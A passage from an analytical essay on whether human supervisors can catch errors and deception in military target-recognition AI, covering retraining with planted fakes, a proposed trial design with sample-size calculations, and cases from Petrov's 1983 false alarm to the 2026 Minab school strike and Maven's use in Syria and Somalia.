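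Training with planted fakes has the most promising evidence as a way to help people catch rare errors. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. They succeeded with a series of short retraining periods in which targets were common and people learned at once whether each answer was right. People remained willing to report targets for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

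Supervisors could start each shift with 40 pictures, half of them fakes that had fooled the classifier, and see the correct answer after each one. At ten seconds a picture, this would take about seven minutes. It would probably also lead to more wrongful overrides, because the retraining made people more willing to report a target without making them better at recognising one. Commanders would have to decide whether catching more of the classifier's errors was worth losing some targets.

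Commanders could also use planted fakes to measure how well their supervisors perform, which they can rarely learn from combat. With 150 planted fakes and a catch rate near 60%, a unit could estimate the rate to within about eight percentage points. Planting them in recorded footage would be safest, since a real weapon could be aimed at a planted target in a live system if the software failed to withdraw the target after approval.

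The estimate would apply only to the kinds of fakes that the unit planted. The war games that Chinese military writers recommend have the same limit, and so did the retraining of Patriot crews after 2003. Trainers could partly address this by reserving some types of decoy for testing.

### A trial that could settle the question

Very little research combines deception with human review. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) found that only nine papers in a list of 9,275 on adversarial AI from 2021 to 2025 dealt meaningfully with human factors. Their count is probably too low, because it includes no paper on human perception from 2023, although Veerabadran and colleagues published their experiments on how altered images influence people that year. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be less than 1% of the list.

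The military experiments on cues do not fill this gap, because none of them had an opponent trying to fool both the software and the person. In most, participants also had to search for something, whereas a supervisor has to approve or reject what the software has found. A better trial would use trained operators, a current classifier and footage of real vehicles, decoys, camouflage, printed patches and unfamiliar terrain. Researchers would first run the classifier on all the footage to find out which cases it gets wrong.

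They would then randomly assign operators to groups. One group would see the footage without labels, and another would see it with the classifier's labels and cues. If both groups accepted most of the decoys, the decoys themselves would be fooling people. If only the second group did, the classifier's suggestions would be the problem. A third group could look at the footage before seeing those suggestions, to test whether that solves it. A fourth could receive the retraining with planted fakes.

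The number of cases needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups with catch rates p₁ and p₂, the number of classifier errors that each group has to review is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Each group needs about 150 cases that fool the classifier if a study is to tell a 60% catch rate from a 75% one, and about 350 to tell 60% from 70%. These figures assume a 5% risk of a false positive (z = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (z = 0.84).

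Wolfe's results suggest that people would catch far more fakes in a test with 150 fakes and 150 real targets than they would if fakes were rare. That test would take only 300 trials per group. If only 0.6% of cases are deceptions that fool the classifier, as in the example of 10,000 detections at the start, showing each group 150 of them would take 25,000 trials.

That sounds impractical, but many operators can share the work. If each operator reviews 500 cases at ten seconds each, the session lasts about 83 minutes and includes three cases that fool the classifier. Fifty operators would provide the 25,000 trials. The researchers would need somewhat more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With m such cases per person and a correlation of ρ between that person's answers, the number of cases has to rise by a factor of

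1 + (m − 1)ρ

With three cases per operator and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.2, so each group would need 60 operators and 30,000 trials. Four groups would need 240 trained operators, which would be hard for a university to recruit but possible for a large military. Testing decoys, camouflage, patches and unfamiliar conditions separately would take about four times as many trials.

The large number of ordinary cases would also let the researchers measure how often supervisors wrongly override the classifier, which can determine whether review reduces total errors. A group that wrongly overrode the classifier on 1% of 150 real targets would do so only once or twice, far too few times to measure the rate. With 25,000 mostly correct outputs, the researchers could estimate the rate to within roughly 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

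Ten seconds per case would suit a test of rapid approvals. For planned strikes, researchers could give operators five minutes and access to maps, earlier pictures and reports from other sensors. Fifty operators would then need about 42 hours each. Comparing the two versions would show how much the extra time and outside information improve the catch rate, which matters because defenders of human review rely on both.

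The trial should also include an opponent who learns from the first round. A red team could study which fakes the supervisors caught, then build new ones for a second round with the same classifier and displays. If the catch rate fell from 75% to 40%, that would suggest that supervisors had learned to recognise particular tricks. If it stayed near 75%, they would have shown that they could handle deception nobody had prepared them for.

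## How people have performed in unfamiliar situations

Until someone runs such a trial, real incidents are the best evidence of how trained crews respond to the unexpected when lives are at stake. In the best-known incidents, no enemy was trying to deceive the crew. Most of the machines involved were radars and warning computers rather than image classifiers, so the lessons apply only partly to target recognition.

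### Five missiles that did not exist

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to judge whether the attack was real, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm.

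Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made no sense. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although real missiles would have needed several more minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. He later put the odds that the alert was real at about even. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, a condition new to the system.

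The number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm for anyone who accepted Petrov's premise. Suppose a real attack and a false alarm were equally likely before he considered the number. If a real attack had a 1 in 100 chance of starting with just five missiles, and a faulty system had a 1 in 2 chance of reporting so few, then a false alarm was 50 times as likely as a real attack, and the chance of a real attack was about 2%.

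But the premise could have been wrong. An enemy who knew of it could have opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, and the same reasoning would have delayed the response. Petrov was right, but he relied on the kind of expectation that Heuer advises deceivers to exploit. He was also in a good position to wait, because the radars would soon have detected any real missiles. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

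### An airliner that seemed to dive

Petrov's expectations led him to reject false data, but on 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes trusted its expectations over correct data. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:17 and the crew began sending warnings at 10:19. At 10:24 the Vincennes fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

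The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar and computers, had tracked the aircraft correctly. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the first official account with Rear Admiral William Fogarty's later investigation. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, had said publicly that the plane was diving, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, at 10,000 feet, and inside the corridor.

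When parts of Fogarty's findings on the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that sailors under the pressure of combat had misread the radar data and given the captain, Will Rogers, faulty information. The Secretary of Defense approved the findings that August, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). A sailor had wrongly linked a military identification code to the airliner and reported an F-14 fighter, and others then seem to have perceived an attack. The investigators thought this was probably "scenario fulfillment", or unconsciously distorting evidence to fit an expected story.

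Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He also had reason to fear waiting, because an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark a year earlier and killed 37 sailors. Someone in the control room suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight, but this didn't stop the attack.

The crew treated the airliner's silence as a sign of a threat. The International Civil Aviation Organization found that the warnings had gone out on the wrong frequency, according to Iran Chamber Society, so the silence was weak evidence of one.

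Blaming only the sailors may be unfair. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether a plane was climbing. The airliner's track number had also changed, and the system had given the old number to a distant aircraft that was descending, so someone who looked up the old number could have read that aircraft's altitude instead. A clearer display might have prevented either mistake, but a more accurate radar would not have.

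### Patriot crews in 2003

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, people acted on false information from the system. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them. They fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

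A British board of inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic from headquarters and had almost no information beyond what their own system provided.

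On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Hawley noted that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how officers ordered the launchers to be made ready, thinking that this was preparation and that they would still decide whether to fire. But one battery was in automatic mode, so making its launchers ready allowed the system to fire without a further decision.

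Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that an enemy radar had locked on to the aircraft, and fired at a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt. The pilot was highly trained but had as little independent information as the Patriot crews did.

### Silence from a friendly jet

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea after mistaking them for anti-ship missiles. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from a mission against the Houthis, who had just attacked the carrier's group with drones and missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

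The ship's displays had marked the two jets as "unknown", not as missiles. But according to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an article by the retired cruiser captain Kevin Eyer, the ship's task during an air attack was to shoot down anything it had not positively identified as friendly. Under that rule, "unknown" comes close to meaning "hostile". A classifier that leaves doubtful objects unlabeled may therefore add little safety if its users have orders to treat them as targets.

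Jets normally send an automatic coded reply that identifies them as friendly. The cruiser's equipment for receiving these replies had failed repeatedly, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over without knowing that it was faulty. A missing reply is weaker evidence that an object is hostile when the equipment often misses replies. Suppose nine in ten approaching objects are friendly jets and the rest are hostile and never reply. If the equipment misses only 1% of jets, an object that gives no reply has a 92% chance of being hostile. If it misses half of them, the chance is 18%. Operators who didn't know about the fault could therefore have reasoned correctly from what they believed and still greatly overestimated the chance that an object was hostile.

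Other sources of information had failed as well. The data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. People on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so its crew had had little chance to learn the group's habits.

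Even so, the Navy's investigation found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to speak up forcefully, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a lack of joint training and poor cohesion among the causes. The officer who could have ordered a ceasefire did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so preventing even the attack on the second jet would have required an almost immediate order.

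Eyer wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources. By his account, one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced, and another had recognised its radar emissions. The second operator reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not persistently enough for anyone to act. If this is right, several people had correctly identified the jet as friendly, but the captain never heard this from any of them.

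The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. One of the faults in the identification system also affected other kinds of ship, so another crew might have been misled by the same missing signal.

### A school on an old target record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. UN and Iranian officials gave an early count of at least 168 deaths, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

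The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that it was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target, although by then it had playgrounds and brightly painted walls. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an official said in March that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error about the location.

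These reviewers had far more time than Petrov or any of the missile crews. People would normally have checked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But unless they compared old and new satellite images, they had little reason to doubt the record. Anyone who noticed something odd could have asked for software to search the images for changes, but military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had.

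Three unnamed sources told CNN that the targeting software contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. If accurate, these accounts would make the Minab strike a failure to use existing safeguards. It would help to know how many other targets carried the same alert, because reviewers would have learned little about this building from a warning attached to most of the list.

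AI's role is less clear. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blame old images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Semafor's sources blame people instead. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). Both explanations may be partly true. Software can pass on an old record exactly as designed, while people check it less carefully because they trust the software or have too many targets to review.

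By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its report on the Iran school strike, O'Connor wrote. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and US Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the report's release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

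Twenty-one people could have rechecked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day, taking ten minutes to compare the old and new images of each.

### Maven in Syria and Somalia

People can also misjudge an object that a classifier has detected correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack during the 2019 American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. The survivor, Barakat, lost an arm and says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

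If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly found a vehicle, which people then wrongly judged to be a threat. The usual division of labour, in which the machine finds objects and a person supplies the context, did not prevent this mistake. Without Maven, the observers might not have seen the vehicle.

Shabibi's main argument concerns Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. The article, published by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports that harm rose afterward and that there is no evidence the software reduced it. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified.

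The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the rise, because the war changed at the same time. Common Dreams cites counts of 48 American airstrikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight-year presidency, or six a year, and 63 in 2019 alone. Suppose one strike in ten killed a civilian before Maven, and the software halved that share. The number of strikes that killed civilians would still rise from 0.6 a year to about three. Dividing deaths by strikes would correct for the faster pace, but not for President Trump's decision in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, to relax some of the limits on strikes in Somalia.

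Even the number of deaths is in dispute. US Africa Command told The Intercept (2020) that more than a decade of operations had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars estimates 92 to 167 deaths since 2007, according to Common Dreams. An analysis carried by Hiiraan Online warns that counting strikes by broad criteria can mean attributing other forces' attacks to the United States. Official reviews may also reveal little. Investigators of the strike that killed the woman and child found that the operators had followed standard procedures, according to Pulitzer Center (2023).

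A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and against similar targets. If the military won't release that information, researchers could look for a similar conflict where American forces did not have the software:

estimated effect = (change in Somalia) − (change in the comparison conflict)

with each change measured in civilian deaths per strike. This works only if the two conflicts would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is a lot to assume about two wars. The evidence so far does support a weaker conclusion. Nobody has shown that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, so the military's supporters cannot cite this period as proof that it did.

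### Snow, new angles and false confidence

Supervisors may also have more errors to correct in unfamiliar conditions. Air Force Times reported that Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather and other adverse conditions, which is consistent with Manson's accounts of the software's trouble with snow.

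Those figures are promising for human review but leave out the most useful number, the analysts' accuracy in the same bad weather. If it stayed at 84%, the analysts were more than 50 percentage points ahead of Maven. If snow cut it to 40%, their lead was little more than ten points, smaller than in ordinary conditions. The 84% also does not measure how well the analysts would have corrected Maven's labels after seeing them.

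An AI system's confidence can mislead its supervisor. At an event Defense One covered in 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force system that had been trained to find a single missile using a sensor at one angle. On data from another sensor, looking almost straight down at several missiles, the system was right about 25% of the time, but its estimated accuracy was about 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong". A supervisor who checked only low-confidence detections would have missed most of its errors.

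These results predate Maven's retraining and improvements in image models, so they don't measure the software that militaries use today. But a Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting still captured less than half of targets because they were camouflaged. Current accuracy figures for Maven in snow or forest do not seem to be public.

### Time, independent information and freedom to doubt

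| Case | What the machine or record indicated | Time to decide | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles (false) | A few minutes | Reported a false alarm |
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft (true) | Less than four minutes | Fired |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile (false) | About one minute | Fired |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown aircraft | Minutes, and enough according to the Navy | Fired |
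| Minab, 2026 | A military building (out of date) | Probably 24 to 48 hours | Approved the strike |

Time alone does not explain why Petrov succeeded where others failed. He had minutes, while the Minab reviewers had a day or more. Extra time helps only if people use it to get information that could change their minds. Software can free up some of that time. According to The Washington Institute, an American general credited AI with cutting the delay before threat intelligence reached cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to a few seconds. A crew could use the minutes saved for a second check, or commanders could use them to attack more targets.

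Independent information seems more important, but the second source must not fail for the same reason as the first. Petrov could check the satellite warning against ground radar and what he knew of American plans. A second analyst at Minab reading the same old record would have added almost nothing. The Gettysburg had many nominally independent sources, but faults had weakened several of them at once. A display showing which sources are working would help a crew judge how much to trust a missing reply.

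People also need the freedom to doubt, which depends partly on what happens if they are wrong. Petrov could call the warning false and still learn of a real attack from the radars. Rogers believed he might lose his ship if he waited. A delay would have carried little military risk for the Minab reviewers, but officials were apparently in a hurry. Junior people need this freedom too. A rule that any operator can pause an engagement by voice might have saved the Gettysburg's target, but during a real missile attack it could let one mistaken sailor stop the ship's defense.

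These three conditions are plausible but unproven causes. Investigators look for missed clues after a disaster and nearly always find some. Crews who made the right decision may have missed just as many, but nobody examined their decisions in the same detail.

### Why famous cases give no success rate

People made the right decision in one of the five cases in the table, but these cases can't be used to estimate how often supervisors succeed. Petrov's case is famous because the stakes were nuclear, and the others are famous because people died or nearly did. When an operator correctly leaves an airliner alone, the decision usually attracts no attention.

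Patriot's rate of friendly fire in the 2003 Iraq war depends heavily on what one counts. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the war and that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,500 sorties but 18% of the 11 targets they engaged. Neither figure measures the share of potential mistakes that crews caught because, as with the reviews of 1991 and 1999, nobody recorded the mistakes they avoided.

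Armed forces could collect that missing number by logging every rejected target and every near miss, then checking a random sample of approvals against later evidence. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine decides. Checking the more than 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran in this way could show whether Minab was a rare failure or whether similar failures went unnoticed.
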